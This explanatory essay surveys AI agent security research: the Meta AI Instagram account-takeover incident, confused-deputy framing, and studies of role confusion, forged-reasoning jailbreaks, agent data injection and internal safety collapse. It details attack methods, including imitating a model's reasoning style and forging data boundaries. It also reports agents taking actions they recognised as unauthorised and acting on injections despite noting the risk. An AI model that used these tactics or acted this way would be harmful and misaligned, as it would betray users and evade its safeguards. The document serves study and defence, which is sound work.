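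Account recovery is harder to secure than a compiler because the rightful owner, like a stranger, may be unable to log in. Hardy's customer could hand over a capability for his own file, but someone who has forgotten a password has nothing equivalent to offer. If the system sends reset links only to the email address on file, it does not need to verify who is asking, and a stranger's request only sends the owner an unexpected email. This method fails people who have lost both their password and their old mailbox. They are the ones with an honest reason to ask for a new address, and the company needs some other proof that they own the account.

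### Why a plain request was enough

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the hacker politely asks the assistant to link a new address to the target's account. He doesn't need a hidden instruction, and he doesn't imitate a system message or claim to work for Meta. astral100 quotes Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, as saying that the attack "hardly even qualifies as a prompt injection".

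The assistant correctly treated the message as a user's request, and the role tag would have been accurate, but the assistant needed to know which user was writing. The request was hardly a jailbreak, because Meta had built the assistant to reset passwords. An account's owner and a thief could have sent the same words, so a model could not have told them apart by reading more carefully.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the assistant to human support staff, who are also eager to help and can be tricked. The comparison suggests that a warier assistant would have been safer. astral100 expects wariness to help only a little, because a model's judgement is probabilistic and an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

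*Otto Support*, from Bishop Fox, a security firm that sells penetration tests, describes a fictional help desk that the firm built as a hacking exercise. The tester opens an ordinary customer account, adds notes to other customers' tickets and eventually obtains a support agent's permissions. Along the way, he deceives and pressures the model into actions that it "had correctly identified as malicious or unauthorized". The firm also planted ordinary access faults and gives no success rate, so the exercise cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere. But it illustrates that a model can recognise an action as unauthorised and still take it, which an access check would prevent.

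### Whether a human clerk would have refused

Arguably, the assistant took over from human clerks whose discretion had been an unwritten part of the access rules. A rule that support staff may change a customer's email address is reasonably safe if every clerk takes it to mean "once you are satisfied that this is the customer". When a company gives a program the same permission, it passes on the written rule without that condition. The compiler's licence made old code unsafe in a similar way.

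The argument only partly fits this incident. According to Meta, the missing condition was explicit, since the system was supposed to compare the two addresses and a bug prevented it. A clerk relying on the same code might also have sent the link, assuming the system had already checked. Clerks also make their own mistakes, as Goldin's comparison implies.

It is also unclear whether Instagram had many human clerks for the assistant to replace. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog, Cybersecguru, as saying that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. For many people, the assistant probably replaced a slow queue, and the delays may have unintentionally protected accounts.

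The argument is more convincing about the scale of the damage. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* contrasts a representative who wrongly approves one request with a system that repeats the mistake around the clock. If Meta's figures are right, an average of up to 460 people a day lost their accounts because of the assistant's mistake. Clerks handling that many requests might have noticed a pattern, and one of them might have hesitated over a former president's account that had been inactive for nine years. A company can replace these informal checks with rules, such as limiting the number of resets or sending requests about prominent accounts to a specialist, but only if someone realises that the clerks had been providing them.

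### The same fault in formal terms

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define security for agents in a way that takes account of who is asking. They start from the fact that the same action can be legitimate in one setting and a violation in another. An instruction to delete a certain file, for example, may be routine cleaning or sabotage. They therefore judge each action against an execution context, which contains everything relevant to whether the action is authorised at step t:

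C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, M_t is the agent's memory (including its system prompt), and E_t is the state of the outside systems it works with. S_auth,t is the set of sources that the system has authenticated at time t. A source is anything that produces information, such as a user, a tool, a file or the agent itself.

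The last element, G, is a graph of permissions, with an arrow from one source to another if the first may access or influence the second. User A has an arrow to A's calendar but none to user B's. The agent has its own arrows so it can act for the people it serves.

Hardy's confused-deputy problem arises from the agent's permissions. Suppose one agent serves both A and B and can open both calendars. A asks it for B's appointments. If the system checks only whether the agent may open B's calendar, it allows the request, and A sees appointments that the permissions were meant to hide from A.

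Siu and colleagues call an action contextually secure only if it has four properties:

- Task alignment: the agent is pursuing an objective that the user's prompt authorises.
- Action alignment: the particular action serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: the instruction came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information flows only where the permission graph allows.

In the calendar example, the agent does what A asked, and A may be properly logged in, so the first three properties can all hold and only data isolation fails. A defence that tests whether the agent is keeping to its user's task would not detect the failure.

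At Instagram, too, the assistant kept to the task that the person in the chat had set. Data isolation failed because the stranger had no permission for the account. Source authorisation is harder to apply, because Siu and colleagues count logged-out users as unauthenticated, and that includes every owner who needs account recovery as well as the stranger. A recovery tool therefore has to authenticate people some other way before it acts for them, and at Instagram the address check was supposed to do this.

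Under these definitions, this failure also differs from prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an unauthorised source hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Keeping the agent to that task is a sensible defence against such instructions, but it would not have helped at Instagram, where the theft was the task the user gave the agent.

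Testing the four properties requires knowing which input led to an action, where that input came from and what objective the agent is pursuing. Siu and colleagues represent this as oracle functions, which are idealised sources of correct answers that may be impossible to implement perfectly. With a language model, much of this information has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Instagram's case was far easier because the deciding fact was which address belonged to which account, and the company already had that on file.

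### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

Developers usually build agents on a framework, ready-made software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether three such products check a request properly before carrying it out: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

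The paper distinguishes two checks. A capability gate determines which tools the model may use, and per-call authorisation determines whether it may make a particular call with particular values. For example, the gate determines whether the agent can issue refunds, while per-call authorisation determines whether it may refund this amount to this account. The word "capability" is unfortunate here, since a capability in Hardy's sense would identify the particular account and permit only its use.

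Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of fixed versions of each product. By default, all three had a capability gate but no per-call authorisation. Permission to use a tool therefore counted as permission to make the particular call, unless the developer added a check.

LangChain and LlamaIndex run the tool the model names with the values it supplies. They may check the form of those values, such as whether an account number is text, but a thief's account number would also pass that check. Developers can add human approval to either. Stripe's toolkit restricts which operations an agent may perform, and developers can limit what its access key permits, but within those limits the toolkit forwards the amount and customer the model chooses. Stripe's servers may apply further checks that the public code does not show. Mellafe Zuvic describes these behaviors as design choices that leave developers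 responsible, and does not claim that any of the products has a vulnerability.

A small test confirmed the reading of the code. Mellafe Zuvic wrote a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's and submitted it to LangChain as if a model had produced it. LangChain carried it out against a mock payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. No model took part, so the tests don't show how often models make such calls.

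The paper draws on a separate benchmark of 27 models, in which planted text included a request for an unauthorised action, presented as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, which companies might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attempted it every time, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The trials took place in a sealed test environment, so nothing was stolen, and the averages are reported without confidence intervals.

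The pretext itself had a large effect. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the planted text was a crude request, and in all trials when the text linked the action to the user's task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 3% to 46%.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate called ScopeGate, which checks each call against rules that the operator writes and the model cannot change. It refused the payout call that LangChain had carried out. It also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. It let through all ten legitimate calls in a control test. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the gate and the tests, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent trial would be. The tests did expose one fault: an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number.

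ScopeGate, as published, compares each value in a call with a separate list of permitted values. That suits a merchant with a single payout account. On Instagram, an address can be right for one account and wrong for another. A thief may well have his own address on file for his own account, so a list of all registered addresses could let him through. The operator would have to supply a separate list for each conversation, containing only the address on file for the account the requester named.

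## Experiments on how a model decides who is speaking

In the Instagram case, the stranger's message had the correct role tag, and the assistant lacked only a check on which user had written it. A model can also mistake the role itself, treating text as if it came from a different role than its tag states. In a 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues introduced the term "role confusion" for this error, measured it inside several models, and tested whether it explains why prompt injections work.

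A model may resist an injected order because it registers that the order came from a web page, which has no authority to give orders, or because it learned in training that requests to upload secret files are usually attacks. The first defence works whatever the wording, but the second fails when someone finds a wording unlike the attacks seen in training. A standard test can't distinguish the two, because the model refuses either way. Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences rely mostly on remembered attacks, since models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests often fail almost every time against people who keep adjusting their attacks.

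### How a role probe works

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from those numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe to identify message roles, but ordinary conversations would have made poor training data. Text inside user tags nearly always reads like a question or a request, so the probe could have learned to recognise questions instead of tags.

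They therefore used text with no natural role. For each model, they took 250 passages from collections of web text and made five copies of each, one inside each role's tags. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, appeared once as a user's message, once as a tool's output, and so on. Because the words were identical, the probe could tell the copies apart only by the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers left out the activations of the tags themselves and added random filler text where needed to stop the probe from relying on a token's position.

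The probe is a standard statistical model, a multinomial logistic regression. For a token with activation h, it calculates the probability of each role r as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles. Training the probe sets a list of weights w_r and an offset b_r for each role. Each w_r is a direction in the space of activations, and a role's probability rises as h moves in that role's direction. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of the user role "Userness". Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness are the equivalents for the other roles.

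Before being used, a probe had to identify the tags around neutral text it had not seen and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which it had never trained on. The method worked best on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, where a probe could separate all the roles cleanly. Reasoning was harder to separate in other models, so most of the detailed results about reasoning come from gpt-oss-20b.

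### Style outweighs the tag

The first experiment used a short conversation in which gpt-oss-20b advised a user on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies.

The researchers then removed every tag. The reasoning still averaged 83%, although the probe had learned only the effect of tags and its scores should have dropped sharply without them. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if the user had typed all of it. The reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. It reads like someone's working notes, and this style apparently moves the activations in the same direction as a reasoning tag does, and more strongly than the user tag moves them away.

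To test how general this is beyond one conversation about tomatoes, Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations, put them inside tool tags, and tested four models on them. An agent would find an instruction hidden in a web page inside the same tags.

| Model | Userness inside user tags | Userness inside tool tags | Toolness inside tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
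| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style had a far larger effect than tags. Inside tool tags, Userness fell by 3 to 12 percentage points and Toolness rose in every model, but Userness would have been close to zero if tags decided who was speaking. The models' own replies were even harder to relabel, keeping an Assistantness of 85% to 98% inside tool tags.

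For system text, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, that prompt had a Systemness of about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning had close to 100%. This may explain why moving an instruction from the system role to the user role often doesn't change a model's behavior.

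Ye and colleagues also gave the model 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction it would follow. The ratio had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The role scores therefore help predict the outcome but leave much of it unexplained. Ye and colleagues caution that training on system prompts varies greatly between models.

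The models may still have kept track of the tags in a form the probe would miss, because the probe learned only whichever directions separate the tags in neutral text. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their use of linear probes assumes roles correspond to directions, and that they tested only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Training a probe on conversations with randomly assigned tags, so that style no longer gave the tag away, could test for such a hidden record. If that probe could recover the true tags, the models would have the information they need, and developers would have to train them to use it.

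### Forged reasoning

If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, an outsider who can imitate that style can exploit the model's trust in its own reasoning. People also get fooled about who sent them a message, for instance when they recognise their bank's website by its logo instead of its address. But they rarely mistake a stranger's words for their own thoughts, because their thoughts don't reach them through their eyes and ears. A model, however, reads its own reasoning and other people's words in the same stream of text.

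Ye and colleagues tested this with the 313 harmful requests and the web-browsing agent described earlier. They added a passage to each request that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Another language model wrote these passages. Each request and its passage arrived in a single user message, and the attacker got only one try.

They tested six OpenAI models. Without the forged reasoning, the models answered between 0% and 4% of the harmful requests, and OpenAI's reports give similarly low figures for standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini each answered more than 80%, and the three GPT-5-family models answered between 17% and 52%. The attack also worked on models from three other developers, with success rates of 74% to 92%.

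In the agent test, the hidden order alone led gpt-oss-20b to try to upload the file of secrets in 26% of trials, and the other models in at most 2%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. These figures include failed uploads. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that it should not upload secrets but then acted on the forged reasoning.

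To find out why the forgeries worked, the researchers first replaced the arguments in them with absurd ones, such as that a request was allowed because of the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. If the models had been evaluating the forgeries as claims by the user, the absurd ones should have done much worse.

They then had a language model rewrite the same argument in ordinary prose, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. To see which features of the style mattered, they also changed them one at a time on gpt-oss-20b.

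| What the rewriting changed | CoTness of the passage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The single most characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| The whole style | 20% | 10% |

The starting rate of 61% is lower than the same model's rate of over 80% in the main test, so the rows are best compared with each other. The full rewriting also removed repetition and unusual terms, so the two versions differed in a little more than style. Even so, one two-word phrase accounted for 19 percentage points, though a person reading both versions would hardly notice the difference.

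These were leading models in late 2025. Ye and colleagues' later write-up reports that most leading closed models now resist forged reasoning, but apparently by treating anything that reads like reasoning as suspect, including their own. The researchers consider this a bad tradeoff because the models gain less from reasoning, and their written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to why they acted. Other injections still work on newer models. The write-up cites a May 2026 study in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

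### Whether role confusion causes the failures

If role confusion explains these attacks, those that confuse the model more should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the forged passage in 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, two for each harmful request, one with the reasoning style and one without. When they grouped the attempts by CoTness, the success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. The score depends only on the input, so it is available before the model responds. Forged passages in the reasoning style scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's own reasoning, probably because the imitations exaggerated the style.

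Ordinary injections against agents needed a different test, because users have no uniform style that researchers could remove. Ye and colleagues kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some said the command came from the user, others said it came from a tool or the assistant, and the rest named no source. Simply saying that the command came from the user was often enough to raise Userness. Templates that did so were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 trials, again on gpt-oss-20b, the injection success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

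An announcement might succeed because it is persuasive, with Userness merely rising alongside. To separate the two, the researchers fitted an equation that includes both:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 A − 0.64 T

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, and U is Userness, from 0 to 1. A is 1 if the template announces a user, and T is 1 if it announces a tool; each is otherwise 0. Among templates that announce the same role, a rise of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The announced role has a smaller, separate effect.

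Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as a cause of the attacks' success. They changed the style of the forged passages, so their results are good evidence that style affects both the role score and the outcome. They are weaker evidence that the change in the score causes the outcome. The 626 attempts included both versions of every passage, so anything else the rewriting changed could have produced the same rising curve. For example, models might have learned to comply after any text that sounds like a completed safety check, without classifying it as their own.

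This objection applies less to the agent results, because Userness predicted success even among templates with the same stated role. A more direct test would be to shift the activations along a role's direction, without changing the text, and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI tested an adapted role probe on two other open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They measured Systemness instead of Userness, and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs. The probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. For failed attacks, the AUC was 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Systemness scores therefore rise more with successful attacks than with failed ones, as the theory of role confusion predicts.

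Another method, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks, reaching 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. So role confusion may be only one of several internal changes that accompany a successful injection, and perhaps not the one closest to the model's decision. Gupta and Tembey add that the differences between successful and failed attacks could partly reflect the attacks' wording, length or type.

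### Misreading the role or ignoring its rank

A model may follow an instruction it should not because it misidentifies the instruction's role, as the term "role confusion" implies, or because it identifies the role correctly but ignores its priority. In earlier experiments, moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged, which fits both explanations. Fixing the first problem requires a clearer signal of where text came from, while fixing the second requires training the model to act on a signal it already has.

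Ye and colleagues argue that the failure is in perception, meaning what the model's activations encode. The absurd arguments are their best behavioural evidence, because a model that recognised the passage as a user's claim would have had every reason to reject it. They later repeated the attack on another set of harmful requests, with a system prompt that warned of forged reasoning. The success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell by only 5 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, to 92% and 83% respectively. The models often acknowledged the warning in their reasoning but still failed to identify the forgery, which looks more like a failure to recognise the forged passage than an unwillingness to follow the system prompt.

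Role confusion also occurs without an attack. Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Claude, Anthropic's model, writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that needs a user's permission could in effect give itself that permission. The model is following what it takes to be the user's instruction, so disregard for rank is a less natural explanation.

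The follow-up results may not apply to larger models, which can sometimes detect when someone has altered their earlier output. None of the models tested was large enough to show this ability. But larger models may detect the changes because the inserted text is out of character or inconsistent with the rest, in which case they would still be judging text by how it reads. Only experiments on the largest models could settle whether they do.

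Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the alternative in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injection. The probes reached AUCs of 0.964 and 0.945 even on the base versions of two Qwen models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. These models encode that an injection is present, but their assistant versions do not reliably act on that information.

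Gupta and Tembey report on 634 cases in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47.0%, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not mention the risk.

These results conflict with the role-confusion account less than they seem to. A model can recognize that a passage looks like an attack and still mistake the user for its author. But role confusion alone can't easily explain the 47% of cases in which the model had the warning it needed, in words, and followed the injection anyway. Models probably fail in both ways, by misreading roles and by acting despite a warning, though the evidence for misread roles is stronger for forged reasoning than for injections in general.

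A third explanation is that each role combines where text came from with how far to trust it, although text from the same source can vary in reliability. Tool output may be the result of a calculation, which a model should rely on, or a page written by a stranger. When search results contradict a user's surprising claim, a model is often right to believe the results. If most tool output in training is reliable, a model could correctly identify a web page as tool output and still trust it too much.

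### Forged facts instead of forged orders

A model that never confused two message roles would still be vulnerable to an attack that forges facts within a single role. Choi, Kim and colleagues published such an attack, called agent data injection, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026). When an agent fetches an email, the sender's address and the body arrive together as tool output, under the same tag. The mail service vouches for the address, but the sender can put anything in the body. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for the part the service vouches for. For example, the body of one email might look to the model like the end of that email followed by a second one from a trusted colleague.

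Choi and colleagues compare this with the better-known attack, which they call instruction injection. Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text, and let ‖ mean that one text has another inserted into it. In both attacks the attacker can add text only to D_U. If an instruction injection succeeds, the model responds as though the text had been among the instructions:

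LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

If an agent data injection succeeds, the model responds as though the text had been among the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The attack works because a model infers where one item of data ends and the next begins. Ordinary software follows exact rules about punctuation and treats a wrong or disabled mark as plain text, but models often accepted incorrect marks as real boundaries. In tests on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged items misled the models in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases on structured data, such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases on web pages. As with forged reasoning, the imitation worked much better when it looked right overall. Forged items with an incomplete structure misled the models in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases.

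The researchers demonstrated the attack on commercial agents. In one case, a user asked a browsing agent to summarise product reviews. A planted review imitated the entry for a "Read More" button but carried the identifier of the "Buy Now" button, so the agent placed an order when it tried to read more reviews. In another, a developer told a coding agent to apply a fix only if the project's maintainer had suggested it. A stranger posted a comment containing text that looked like a separate comment by the maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer. In a third, an attacker forged the record of a code review that had never taken place, and the agent accepted the malicious code.

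In each case the agent kept to the user's task. The developer had even told the coding agent whose advice to accept, and the agent followed that rule, but it read the author's name from text that the stranger controlled. The agent had nothing like a browser's Origin header to show where the text came from.

An agent that resists forged orders may therefore still act on forged facts. Choi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on an agent using GPT-5.2. Forged orders succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, and forged facts in 49.1% of 108. A second model checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 forged-fact attempts through without comment, because the actions did fit. It sent the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

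Asking the user for approval helped little. The coding agents asked before running commands, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged facts and made the commands look routine. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, asked before clicking but did not specify which button it would click.

Making the structure unpredictable helped more. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the button attack because it gives each page element a random identifier, which someone writing a review cannot guess. Adding random characters to data field names reduced the attacks' success rate in the agent test from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a list of transactions, so they did not depend on any particular field name.

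Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped all 108 attacks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. The outlet knew of no public report that anyone had used the attack outside the researchers' demonstrations.

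## Work assignments that call for content the model would refuse

Even when no text imitates another role, a model can write harmful content that it would refuse if asked directly, because it finds that a step in a professional task requires it. *Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure internal safety collapse. Unlike the forged reasoning in the previous section, such a task can come with accurate role tags and an accurate description of the work.

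### Jobs that only harmful content completes

Wu and colleagues define the failure informally. A model M, trained to refuse harmful requests and working as an agent with professional software, exhibits internal safety collapse if there is a legitimate task τ and a harmful output h for which both of these hold:

1. M refuses when a user asks for h directly.
2. M produces h while carrying out τ, because τ cannot succeed without it.

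In one example, a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program that detects abnormal text. The model gave technical advice. Such a program needs examples of both normal and abnormal text, so the model then wrote some toxic examples. The user asked for longer ones, in several languages and on more sensitive subjects. The model reasoned that the request had a legitimate research purpose and complied.

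Models did this only inconsistently in ordinary conversations, so Wu and colleagues designed jobs that trigger it reliably. Each job combines a professional task, data that the model has to supply, and a software check that passes only if the data include the sensitive content. Their benchmark, ISC-Bench, contains 53 of these jobs across eight disciplines, including 16 from computational biology, seven from pharmacology and toxicology, and five from AI safety and machine learning. Depending on the field, the sensitive content may be hate speech, attack code or the structure of a poison.

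Wu and colleagues kept a scenario in the benchmark only if it passed two tests. Five openly available models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, had to produce the sensitive data when given the job, and GPT-5.2 had to refuse to produce the same data when asked for it directly. (The paper is inconsistent about the first test, requiring all five models to produce the data in one place and only one in another.) The contrast between jobs and direct requests is therefore partly a result of selection, since any scenario that did not show it was discarded. Selection also partly explains their finding that no model refused any type of task outright. It does not guarantee the main results, however, because those come from four models, and only one of them, GPT-5.2, was used to select scenarios.

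### What the 95.3% measures

The headline result is a "worst-case" failure rate that averages 95.3% across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. It comes from three of the 53 scenarios, all in AI safety and machine learning. In each, the model had to supply test data for real software: a classifier that labels chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, a classifier for toxic comments, and a toolkit that finds outliers in data.

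Wu and colleagues used these jobs to try to elicit the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public test set, in three settings. In the first, the model received the whole job in a single prompt. In the second, it was first given between one and 20 completed examples. In the third, it worked as an agent that could open files and run code, with only a brief instruction to finish the job.

| Model | Single prompt, average of three tasks | Agent, average of three tasks | Highest rate in any task and setting |
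|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 77% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 | 97% | 74% | 100% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 95.3% |

"Worst-case" refers to the last column. Wu and colleagues took the highest rate each model reached in any combination of task and setting, and averaged the four to get 95.3%. Those maxima come from different combinations: Grok reached 100% with a single prompt, while Claude reached 94% as an agent. The highest four-model average for any single combination was about 94%. The worst case is a reasonable measure for misuse, because an attacker can choose whatever works best on each model. The averages of 92% and 83% describe the experiments as a whole better, and they are also high.

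GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each response for harm from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning extremely harmful and highly useful to the attacker, counted as a failure, so some of the remaining responses were not refusals but contained milder harmful content. Human reviewers checked the results for Claude and GPT-5.2 in the single-prompt and worked-example settings. The failure rates they found ranged from 70% to 93%, either equal to GPT-4o's or up to 12 percentage points lower. GPT-4o may have overstated the rates somewhat, but not enough to change the overall finding.

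What the models wrote also depended on the software in the job. For the toxic-comment classifier, they mostly produced slurs and profanity. For the classifier of chatbot replies, they produced complete answers, such as working code when the behaviour was writing a malicious program. The harmful behaviours were the same in both tasks, but human reviewers found that GPT-5.2 failed 70% of the time on the first and 86% on the second.

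### Whether an adversary is involved

Wu and colleagues stress that their method uses no adversarial prompt, meaning that nobody disguises the request in code, argues with the model or asks it to play a part. They compared the single-prompt jobs with 14 published jailbreaks that use such tactics. The most effective jailbreak averaged 51% across the four models, compared with 92% for the jobs.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a made-up job would work as well as a real one. GPT-5.2 failed 97% of the time when the job was a genuine test of a safety classifier, 43% when the job was made up, with no real software behind it, and 23% when the task was ordinary question answering that didn't require harmful responses. They conclude that the model responds to what a real task requires and is not merely falling for a deception. The pattern was much weaker in DeepSeek V3.2, which failed 98%, 94%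 and 73% of the time in the same three conditions.

A prompt without adversarial wording can still come from an attacker. The classifiers in the experiments are public, so a person who wants harmful text can build a genuine-looking job around one of them as easily as a moderation team can. Wu and colleagues did much the same. They aimed each scored job at a particular harmful behaviour, and one of their design conditions was that the prompt contain no malicious instructions that would trigger the model's safeguards. They report costs as low as $0.002 per "attacker goal". In a later revision of the paper, they present the framework as a tool for automated attack testing.

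Whether such a job is a jailbreak depends on who sent it and why, as with the hypothetical batch of sample insults. The prompt does not include this information, which is why the failure resembles the confused-deputy problem.

### Whether more capable models fare worse

Wu and colleagues also claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their main evidence comes from the agent setting, where Claude and GPT-5.2, the stronger pair on a standard test of programming ability, failed more often than Gemini and Grok. With a single prompt, however, Gemini and Grok failed more often.

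Wu and colleagues' explanation of the agent results accounts for the reversal. The weaker agents produced less harmful content because they finished less work. They often misread the job, tried to reinstall software they already had, or got stuck on side issues until they ran out of turns. These problems disappeared when everything they needed was in one prompt.

The revised paper includes a similar result for Qwen 2.5-14B, an older and smaller model. The model produced unsafe content in 22% of cases when it received only the job, and in 96% after seeing one completed example. The initial rate was low because the model was confused about the task, not because it refused.

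These results show that a model can do a harmful job only if it is capable of the work involved. Developers should therefore not take a weak model's low failure rate as a sign of safety, or expect the rate to stay low as the model improves. But the results don't show that greater ability weakens refusal. The four models come from four companies with different safety training, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of ability from that of training. A better test would compare successive models from one company on jobs that all of them can complete.

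### How often ordinary work needs such content

A failure rate of 92% does not mean that models produce harmful content in 92% of professional work. For harmful content of this type, the overall risk is a product:

P(harmful output) = P(the job needs it) × P(the model supplies it, given that the job needs it)

The rate of harmful output depends on how often a job calls for harmful content and how often the model then produces it. The experiments estimate only the second factor. If one job in 10,000 called for harmful content and the model produced it 92% of the time, about nine jobs in 100,000 would result in harmful output. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that they chose the workflows to bring out the failure, and that the results do not estimate how common it is in ordinary tasks. An attacker, however, writes the job himself, so the first factor is 1.

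Wu and colleagues argue that the first factor is growing, since almost every profession has software that handles sensitive data and developers keep publishing more. Their argument probably overstates the problem for ordinary work. Software that can process dangerous data usually gets it from somewhere other than a language model. A moderation team has messages that users have reported, and a chemist can look up a compound in a database. The failure can occur only when the model has to make up the content, and the clearest case is writing test or training examples.

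Some worthwhile jobs do require content that a model would refuse to write. In the revision, Wu and colleagues further trained the toxic-comment classifier on text that models had produced in the experiments, then tested it on a separate public benchmark for hate-speech detection. Its score for detecting insults rose from 0.45 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed insults and false alarms. OpenAI's rule that models may process harmful text but not add to it would prohibit this use.

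The remaining 50 scenarios are harder to assess. A language model judged whether the output contained sensitive data, which is a lower standard than harm. For instance, the benchmark counts the structure of potassium cyanide as sensitive, but chemistry textbooks contain it. Wu and colleagues note that scoring these scenarios for harm would require experts from each field, and that whether an output is a failure or acceptable professional use depends on context.

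Models newer than those of late 2025 also fail. For the revision, Wu and colleagues tested the top 25 models on LMArena, a public ranking, along with some newer ones, and each failed in at least one configuration. Their public list now has cases from 62 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. One failure per model shows that the problem persists, but does not show how often the newer models fail.

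### Refusal under different stated purposes

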